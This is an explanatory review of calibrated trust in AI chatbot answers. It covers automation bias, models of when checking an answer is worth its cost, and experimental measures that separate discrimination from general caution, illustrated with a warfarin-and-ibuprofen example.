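# Calibrated trust and the checking of AI answers in high-stakes decisions

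## Trust, skepticism, checking and reliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is, both overall and from case to case. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial control, and researchers now apply it to people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots. Chatbots give many correct answers, but they also give plausible false ones, called hallucinations, which can be as fluent and confident as the correct ones. Anyone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a legal deadline therefore has to decide how much to rely on the answer and whether to check it first. Someone who checks the answer may have calibrated trust, or may just check everything.

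Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. She generally trusts its health answers, but she doubts this one because a pharmacist once told her to be careful with painkillers. She reads the warfarin leaflet, finds a warning about serious bleeding, and doesn't take the ibuprofen.

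Her good opinion of the chatbot is trust. Her unease is skepticism, which means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Reading the leaflet is checking, or verification, which means testing an answer against another source, one's own work or another person. Reliance means letting the AI's answer affect the decision, so her decision about the ibuprofen shows how far she relies on the chatbot.

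Specialists ask chatbots similar questions. In September 2025, *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* gave GPT-5 the medication lists of intensive-care patients and asked it for the major or contraindicated interactions. Checking its answers also required a second source, a clinical decision support system.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behavior

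*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This review is the field's common starting point. A quarter of the core articles on trust in AI cite it, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023).

Earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, and sometimes for the risky act itself. Lee and See put these in sequence. People's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude toward it, the attitude shapes their intentions, and they act on those intentions if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behavior.

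Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that doing so would take more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, a traveler with no other way to read a foreign medicine label will use a translation app even if she has little trust in it. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue that a trust questionnaire is a poor guide to whether people use AI advice well.

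### What it means for trust to be calibrated

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centered on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for calibrating how much people rely on decision aids. Lee and See built on that work and described three aspects of the match between trust and capability.

Calibration, in their narrow sense, is the overall match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They draw it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it, where trust exceeds capability, and distrust lies below it.

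Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Specificity is how closely trust matches differences between a system's parts and changes over time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode of a system according to how good it is. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in how good the system is, including those caused by a change in the situation, rather than just the long-run average.

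Overall calibration is not enough. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines and gets 90 right. It correctly answers 78 of the 80 questions about common drugs, but only 12 of the 20 about unusual combinations. Someone who gives every answer a 90 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average, but she overtrusts the answers about unusual combinations, which are right 60 percent of the time, and slightly undertrusts the rest. She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell which answers deserve reliance, so she doesn't know which ones to check.

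Real systems have shown this kind of unevenness. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of research on AI and medicines, describes a test in which GPT-4 gave correct dosage recommendations about 84 percent of the time, with accuracy that varied across diseases and organ systems. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current chatbots, but it illustrates how a single average can hide large differences. Temporal specificity is also difficult with chatbots, because a company can replace the underlying model without changing the page the user sees. Trust based on experience with last year's model may then be too high or too low.

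Lee and See also say that people can base their trust in automation on information about its performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A chatbot user sees little of the process and can judge performance only by finding out whether past answers were right, not by how fluently they were worded.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

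The terms for getting reliance wrong come from aviation and process control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

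Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms. Wong and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals, where frequent, unspecific alerts tire clinicians, and they ignore many medication safety warnings. The Therac-25 is a severe medical case of misuse. Software failures in this radiation therapy machine caused grave harm while its operators relied on it.

Overreliance is relying on an AI more than its reliability warrants, and underreliance is relying on it less. Experimenters often use a simpler measure. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This measure is easy to apply, but it can give a different result from the broader definition. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 and a user has no practical way to spot the wrong answer. Accepting all 100 answers may be quite reasonable if an error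 would do little harm, but an experimenter using the simpler measure would still count one case of overreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not announce it, and commission errors, in which a person follows an automated instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. The term has since entered European law through the EU's AI Act, which requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of this tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*).

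An early experiment shows that people can rely on a machine even when they know it can be wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who worked through a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Six times the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

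Yet these students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They overrelied on the aid even though their trust in it, so far as that estimate measures it, was too low. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more commission errors. Overall, the aid helped students respond correctly to more events, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

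In a second experiment, Skitka tried to get people to check. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "verify" to the instruction on the screen. Teaching them about omission and commission errors did help. Participants who had this training followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The main results are counts of errors, so they don't show whether the participants who went wrong never looked at the gauges, or looked and followed the aid anyway.

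### The steps before reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who receive false information from an AI chatbot while trying to do something else, such as choose a product or get health advice. They argue that this research often fails to distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance. They also separate attempted from successful verification, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

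The warfarin case can go several ways, and all of the people below received the same wrong answer.

| What the person does | Doubts the answer | Checks it | Finds the error | Takes the ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice at once | No | No | No | Yes |
| Feels uneasy but follows the advice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reads the leaflet and overlooks the warning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
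| Reads the leaflet and finds the warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dismisses the advice because a chatbot gave it | Yes | No | No | No |

A study that records only whether people relied on a chatbot's wrong answer cannot distinguish those who never checked it from those who read the leaflet but missed the warning. Among people who rejected the answer, it also cannot distinguish those who found the error from those who distrust all chatbots and would have rejected a correct answer too. These distinctions matter because a better source or a clearer leaflet could help people who check and miss the error, but people who never doubt the answer need a reason to doubt it.

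Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which doubts about AI did not always stop people from relying on it. Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in an AI's responses to 77 participants. One habit that distinguished the participants who overrelied most was accepting misinformation despite hesitation. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced their reasoning.

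The review's table of 18 studies shows how little research covers the earlier steps. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine verification, two examine skepticism, and none examines all three. Even these counts are generous, since a study could qualify by trying to provoke doubt or checking without observing either directly. Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers often infer skepticism from a change in reliance. Some use people's own reports instead, which can mislead. In one experiment, people using an AI search tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest looking at what users did, such as whether they opened a source or revised an answer.

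The review also distinguishes two origins of doubt. Output-based skepticism starts from something in the response, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the reader already knows. Category-based skepticism starts from knowing that a type of content is error-prone or high-stakes, as with policy provisions or medical guidance. The woman with the bad back had mainly the category-based kind, since the chatbot's wording gave her no cause for alarm. There is little evidence on category-based skepticism. Studies that use medical questions tend to include no other kind, so they cannot establish whether people scrutinize an answer more because it is medical.

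### High stakes and the cautious checker

A high-stakes decision is one in which acting on a wrong answer causes serious or irreversible harm. When the survey in *Position* (2026) asked participants to name high-stakes uses of AI, the most common theme was "medical", with 55 mentions, followed by "life", with 22. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classified his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. In July 2025 he went into intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

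Researchers differ slightly on which decisions count as high-stakes. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations with an AI, considers how hard an outcome is to undo, how visible it is to outsiders and how much impact it has. Visibility works well as a criterion for office work, where a mistake in a public contract is worse than one in a draft, but less well for private health decisions, because a patient can take a tablet without anyone else seeing.

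Users' caution may not follow the stakes closely. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using an AI agent and found that they were about as wary of the task framed as highest-stakes as they were of the low-stakes ones. On a different task, which was harder to reverse and visible to other people, they withdrew trust and wanted to confirm the action. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show which feature made the difference.

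Two people who both check the chatbot's answer about warfarin can have different checking habits, even though they behave identically on this occasion. One checks selectively, according to risk or doubt. She knows that the chatbot is weak on drug combinations, but she would have accepted its answer about how to store the tablets. The other does blanket checking, which means he looks up everything a chatbot tells him and would continue to do so however much better or worse it became.

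A person who checks every answer a chatbot gives may still have well-calibrated trust in it. They may believe, correctly, that the chatbot is right 98 percent of the time and still look up every answer about their medicines, because a wrong one could put them in hospital. Checking depends on the stakes and the effort involved as well as on trust. So when someone checks an AI's answer before a serious decision, we can't tell from that alone whether their trust is well calibrated or they are just being cautious.

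Being wary of automation does not guarantee that a person will catch its failures. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. Other studies in their review found that some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changed relatively little. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a system can do, but say this needs further investigation.

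## When checking an AI answer is worth the cost

The woman who takes warfarin could accept the chatbot's answer, check it, or ask a pharmacist instead. Accepting a wrong answer could put her in hospital, checking takes time, and doing without the chatbot means losing the benefit of its right answers. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this choice, and their models give a standard for judging when someone checks too little or too much.

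### The simplest rule

Suppose first that a person will use the AI's answer unless a check turns up an error, so she chooses only between accepting and checking. Four quantities matter:

- p, the probability that the answer is wrong
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- d, the detection rate, which is the probability that a check reveals an error when there is one
- c, the cost of the check, in the same unit as L

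If she accepts the answer, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c whatever happens, and she still acts on a wrong answer if the AI errs and she misses the error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats AI-assisted work in the same way: the final output is wrong only when both things happen. The probability of that is p × (1 − d), so the expected cost of checking is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting this from p × L leaves p × d × L − c. She should therefore check when

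p × d × L > c.

| Case | p | d | L | A check saves (p × d × L) | A check costs | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Low stakes | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 4 | 10 | No |
| High stakes, weak check | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | No |
| High stakes, better AI | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 | No |

In the weak-check case, an error would do as much harm as in the first row, but the check finds so few errors that it isn't worth making. The answer still isn't safe to use, because the person faces an expected loss of 50. She would do better to pay 30 for a check that finds 80 percent of errors, which would reduce her expected loss by 40.

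The last row shows that a sensible person may stop checking as the AI improves, so a fall in checking is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But checking can stay worthwhile when the stakes are very high. If L is 100,000, the same check is worth making until the AI's error rate falls below 1 in 8,000 answers.

The relevant p is the error rate for the answer in question, so a user who knows a chatbot is weak on unusual drug combinations will check its answers about them first.

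### Redoing the work and false alarms

After finding an error, the person still has to work out the right answer or pay someone else to, and the new answer may also be wrong. Let r be the cost of redoing the work and w the probability that the new answer is right. Each detected error then saves w × L − r, instead of the full L used in the simplest rule. If w is 0.9 and r is 100, the check in the first row of the table saves 32 instead of 40. That still exceeds its cost of 10, but the smallest loss that justifies the check rises from 250 to about 390.

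A check can also raise a false alarm, by making a right answer look wrong. The person then pays r for nothing, and with probability 1 − w she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With the numbers above, each false alarm costs 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 200. If f is the probability that a check flags a right answer, the full rule is to check when

p × d × (w × L − r) − (1 − p) × f × (r + (1 − w) × L) > c.

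Suppose f is 0.05, meaning that the person wrongly flags 5 percent of right answers. Because right answers are far more common than wrong ones, the check raises false alarms on 4.75 percent of all answers and finds real errors on only 4 percent. The loss from false alarms averages 9.5 per answer, which cuts the saving from 32 to 22.5. If f is 0.2, that loss rises to 38, and checking does more harm than good even when it is free.

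A good checker therefore needs more than a high detection rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a person could detect every error by rejecting every answer. In its model, a checker looks at noisy evidence and decides how suspicious it must be before she rejects an answer. With the same evidence, allowing fewer false alarms means missing more errors. For example, evidence that allows 80 percent detection with a 5 percent false-alarm rate allows only about 56 percent detection with a 1 percent rate. To reduce both false alarms and missed errors, she needs better evidence, which in the model can come from her own skill, more inspection steps or an automated checker.

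### Accept, check or do without

So far, the person has used the AI's answer unless she found a fault in it. If she can also ignore the answer, there are two cutoffs. Kuhle (2026) derives them in *AI-Augmented Research* for readers of scientific papers, who can trust, verify or ignore a paper. Readers know each author's reputation, which in the model is the probability that the author's paper is correct. Using a correct result brings a benefit V, using an incorrect one does damage D, and ignoring the paper brings nothing.

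If verification always works, readers should ignore a paper when the probability that it is correct is below c/V, trust it when the probability is above 1 − c/D, and verify it in between. Below the lower cutoff, a correct result is too unlikely to justify the effort of checking, and above the upper cutoff, an error is too unlikely to justify it. Kuhle also considers checks that miss some errors. In that case, verifying is better than trusting when p × d × L > c, with D in place of L.

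The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. The table uses a benefit of 100 from a right answer, a loss of 1,000 from a wrong one and a checking cost of 10.

| Detection rate | Do without the AI if the answer's chance of being right is | Check if it is | Accept if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 10% | 10% to 99% | above 99% |
| 80% | below 70% | 70% to 98.75% | above 98.75% |
| 10% | below about 91% | never | above about 91% |

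Imperfect checking matters most when the AI's accuracy is low. An AI that is right half the time is useful to someone whose checks never fail, because she can discard the wrong half. Someone who finds 80 percent of errors should ignore the same AI, because the errors she misses do more harm than the right answers do good. Someone who finds only 10 percent should never check, given the resources each check takes here, and should use the AI only if she would use it unchecked.

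Doing without the chatbot's answer is worth nothing in this example, but in practice it usually has some value. The woman with the bad back, for instance, could phone a pharmacist instead. The better and easier that alternative is, the more reliable the chatbot has to be before its answer is worth checking.

People can also make a quick check before deciding whether to make a thorough one. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this choice for language models in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A weak check, such as asking a model the same question several times and seeing whether its answers agree, is fast but fallible. A strong check, such as inspection by a person, takes more resources, and they treat its result as correct. They prove that if the weak check's scores are calibrated, the best policy uses two thresholds. It rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts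 those that score above the upper one, and uses the strong check for those in between.

In the proof, the action chosen at each score is whichever of the three has the lowest expected cost. With the costs in the table, if the weak check gives an answer a 95 percent chance of being right, accepting it carries an expected loss of 50, rejecting it gives up an expected benefit of 95, and the strong check costs 10. At 99.5 percent, the expected loss from accepting falls to 5, so the strong check is no longer worth making.

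A weak check is calibrated if, for example, the answers it scores at 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. Kiyani and colleagues show that to be useful, it must also be sharp, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A weak check that gave every answer the same score, equal to the AI's average accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Lee and See's contrast between overall calibration and finer distinctions applies here to single answers. A chatbot user's first impression of an answer works as a weak check, but it isn't sharp if fluent wrong answers impress her as much as right ones.

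### Limited attention and the charge of complacency

The cost of a check includes whatever else the person could have done with the time. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention to divide among papers. When AI makes papers easier to write, there are more to check, and each check leaves less attention for the others. The cost of checking rises, and the range of papers worth checking shrinks from both ends. With the benefit and loss used above and perfect checks, raising the cost from 10 to 50 narrows the range from 10–99 percent to 50–95 percent. At a cost of about 91, the range disappears, and readers trust or ignore every paper on reputation alone. The range can also widen if AI lowers the cost of checking faster than the cost of writing.

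In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated how a limited budget of effort affects people who search for information online. Each of the 200 users went through 50 sessions of ten results, half of them written by AI. They accepted, checked or discarded each result according to the stakes, their trust in that kind of source and the effort they had left. A user who wanted to check but had no effort left accepted the result. These users checked 34.5 percent of results, while users with unlimited effort checked 70.2 percent. The limit also raised "regret", a measure of the harm from bad choices, by 4 percentage points. The simulation assumes that a check judges an answer correctly 80 percent of the time, and real users may behave differently.

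Researchers who study how people monitor machines faced a similar problem earlier. When an operator missed a failure in an automated system, investigators often called her complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that this judgment requires first working out how often she should have checked the system. An operator cannot watch several instruments at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention optimally. She is complacent only if she checks the system less often than is optimal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

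*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea by assigning costs to how people divided their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. People who used constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than was optimal, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency would have made them less efficient, so complacency does not explain their poor monitoring well.

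However, the standard depends on how researchers set the costs. In this model, the best monitoring strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas under p × d × L > c, a more reliable system should be checked less often. Two researchers who set the costs differently could therefore disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. Checking the automated task then takes the most attention away from other work, so some of what researchers have called complacency may be a reasonable response to a heavy workload.

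### When the worker and the institution have different stakes

At work, the person who checks an answer often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose a wrong answer costs a hospital 1,000 but costs the employee who passed it on only 100. The same check is then worth 40 to the hospital and 4 to the employee (the first two rows of the first table). The employee bears the check's full cost of 10, so she will skip it even if she knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

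*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model of this conflict. A worker chooses the probability that she delegates a task to an AI and how much effort she puts into checking the result. More effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns, because a first look catches the obvious ones and the rest need an outside source or a fresh calculation. One formula the paper uses for the detection rate is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the worker's skill at checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand.

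Their "verification surplus" is the worker's gain from checking minus the cost of checking. In the notation used above, it is p × d × (w × L − r) − c, where L now combines the benefit of success with the loss from failure. Both d and c rise with effort, so she adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves. The model has no false alarms, so work that the AI got right stays right after checking.

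The worker's best choice always takes one of three forms:

- Manual work, for people who do the task cheaply themselves but check poorly.
- Pure delegation, meaning accepting the AI's work unchecked, for people who find the task costly and check poorly.
- Checked delegation, for people who check well enough.

Small differences in skill can move a worker abruptly from one form to another, because her payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks she delegates. She therefore does best by delegating either all of them or none. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes smoother.

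Their example illustrates how a switch can hurt the institution. The AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker. Her higher accuracy when working by hand is therefore worth 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 to her. If the burden of manual work outweighs that gain and she is poor at checking, she delegates all the work to the AI without checking it.

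Suppose manual work takes a worker 1.0 units of effort. She does every task by hand until her checking skill passes a certain level, then delegates every task to the AI and checks the results. At that level she finds about 35 percent of the AI's errors, and switching lowers her success rate from 75 percent to about 74 percent. The effort she saves makes up for this loss for her, but the institution is worse off because it values a success at 26 more than a failure and counts only 30 percent of her effort.

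In this example, getting better at checking lowered the quality of the work, because delegation became attractive before the worker could check well enough. With more checking skill, quality rises above the level of manual work. A better AI can also lower quality, by making delegation attractive to people who check poorly.

Extending earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that when an institution pays for accurate results, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. This happens because checking adds less and less to accuracy. If checking costs 10 and catches 80 percent of errors, the bonus for a correct result has to exceed 250 when the AI errs 5 percent of the time, and 2,500 when it errs 0.5 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues consider paying for the checking itself, where the institution can observe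 it. In their example, this leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of workers whose quality falls.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician from a set of chest X-ray diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7 percent of the time alone and 39.5 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 36.8 percent of the time. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. From these figures, they infer a detection rate of about 9 percent, and under the model this clinician should work without the AI.

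The paper presents this as an illustration of its method, and it is a weak measurement because the gap between 36.8 and 39.5 percent of 38 cases is a single case. The clinician may also have found more errors than the model implies while overruling some right answers, since the model assumes that right answers are never overruled.

### What users rarely know

To apply the cost rule, a person needs to know p and d. Organizations can estimate p. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) assumes the AI's error rates are known, but adds that in practice people generally have to estimate them from cases with both the AI's report and a human-verified label. A hospital could collect such cases in a pilot study, but a patient with a question about her tablets can't, and she can learn little about rare errors from her own experience. If a chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time, she still has a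 36 percent chance of getting 20 right answers in a row.

People can mistake a run of good luck for evidence of safety. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from a site without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

A wrong estimate of p can lead to a wrong decision about whether to check. Someone who believes that an AI errs 1 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent, will value the check in the first table's top row at 8 and skip it, although it is worth 40. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate more than they should and the quality of their work falls more often, while those who underestimate it do more by hand and lose some of its benefits.

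The detection rate, d, is harder to learn than the error rate. When a check finds nothing, the person checking cannot tell whether the answer was right or she missed an error. To measure d, someone has to know where the errors are, so experimenters plant them.

Misjudging d, the share of errors a check finds, also distorts how safe an answer seems after the check. Suppose the AI errs 5 percent of the time and a check raises no false alarms. If the check finds 80 percent of errors, an answer that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If it finds only 10 percent, the chance is still about 4.5 percent. Someone who mistakes the second kind of check for the first will be much too confident in the answer, and will also have spent time or money on the check.

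The detection rate also depends on where the person checks the answer. Asking a second chatbot is easy, but it may make the same mistake as the first and so seem to confirm it. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time.

Checking an answer against an independent source can improve the user's estimate of p, a benefit that the cost rule leaves out. Kiyani and colleagues use this benefit in an algorithm that works without error rates being supplied in advance. It occasionally sends an answer to the strong check even when it would otherwise have accepted or rejected it, and uses the results to adjust its thresholds. A new user of a chatbot has a similar reason to look up some answers that don't seem worth checking, because otherwise she will find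 out about an error only if it does noticeable harm.

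## How to tell calibrated trust from general caution

The most direct way to test whether a person's trust is calibrated is to ask her how likely each of many answers is to be right, then compare her estimates with the facts. Researchers seldom do this. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found no formal analysis of calibration in any of them. Several measured only stated trust or willingness to use the AI. Such ratings can mislead, since stated trust fell further than reliance in one experiment that exposed people to AI errors.

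Most researchers instead look at what people do with the AI's answers and infer from that how well they judge them.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. The switching rate is the share in which the person changes their first answer after seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed. For numerical estimates, some researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure, as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. If the person first guesses 100, the AI's estimate is 200 and the person settles on 150, the weight is 0.5.

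People can often agree with an AI without relying on it. A nurse who already knows the correct dose, for example, will agree with an AI that gives it. Measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer avoids that problem, but neither rate shows whether the AI was right. Someone who rarely switches may be ignoring good advice or sensibly rejecting bad advice.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

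A better measure counts right and wrong AI answers separately.

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI's answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance can fall because a person becomes more cautious about everything or because they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Either change makes them reject more wrong answers, but general caution also makes them reject more right ones. Only the top row of the table shows which change occurred.

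In a trial by Blanchard and colleagues, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures with an AI's help. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. We would expect this result if the participants had mainly become warier of the AI.

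A rise in appropriate reliance doesn't by itself show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, people who accept more of its advice will score better even without that skill. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

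Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing how people spot faint signals in noise, gives each of these two qualities its own number. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who look for errors in AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong statements that a person corrects, and F the share of true statements that she wrongly changes. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

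criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures discrimination. The criterion measures the general tendency to find fault, and a negative value means that the person finds fault readily.

| Reader | Wrong statements changed | True statements changed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
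|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Discriminating and cautious | 95% | 48% | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Cautious only | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.8 |

A reader who is cautious about every statement corrects as many errors as one who can tell right statements from wrong ones, so the two would score the same on a test containing only wrong statements.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The criterion roughly corresponds to what Lee and See call overall calibration, and sensitivity roughly corresponds to what they call resolution.

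### Taking account of the person's first answer

The accept-or-reject table still counts cases in which the AI merely confirmed what the person already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They set aside every case in which the first answer matched the advice, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

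- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Someone who could always tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones would score 100 percent on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do so in practice, because some AI errors are random and come with no clue that the answer is wrong.

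The researchers tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86 percent accurate, but they chose reviews on which it was right half the time. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent.

Participants kept a right answer against wrong AI advice 71.9 percent of the time, so they switched to the AI's wrong answer 28.1 percent of the time. They switched about as often when the AI was right (29.6 percent). Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 percent figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but a general reluctance to change one's mind would produce the same pattern.

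Another group saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 38.9 percent of the time and to wrong advice 30.5 percent of the time, so the gap widened from 1.5 points to 8.3. This is some evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong, but the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant, and participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

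The two ratios can also show a general shift toward the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

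*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including dermatologists' skin cancer diagnoses. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment and was right, people adopted its answer 34 percent of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. Because the same people also resisted 66 percent of right advice, their resistance to wrong advice is weak evidence of vigilance. If one person had produced these pooled rates, her sensitivity would be about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rely on AI too little overall.

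These ratios suit experiments in which everyone has a first answer, but many people ask a chatbot because they have none. The ratios also miss an important kind of successful check. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin had assumed that ibuprofen was safe, the chatbot had given the same answer, and she had then learned from the leaflet that both were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude this case because her first answer matched the AI's, which they regard as collaboration rather than reliance. But it is one of the most valuable cases for a study of checking, since nothing she already knew would have exposed the error.

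Long chatbot answers add another difficulty. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a user may accept one claim and reject another, or let an early suggestion shape the rest of a conversation. They recommend planting errors, recording whether users check, and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

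### Good decisions that turn out badly

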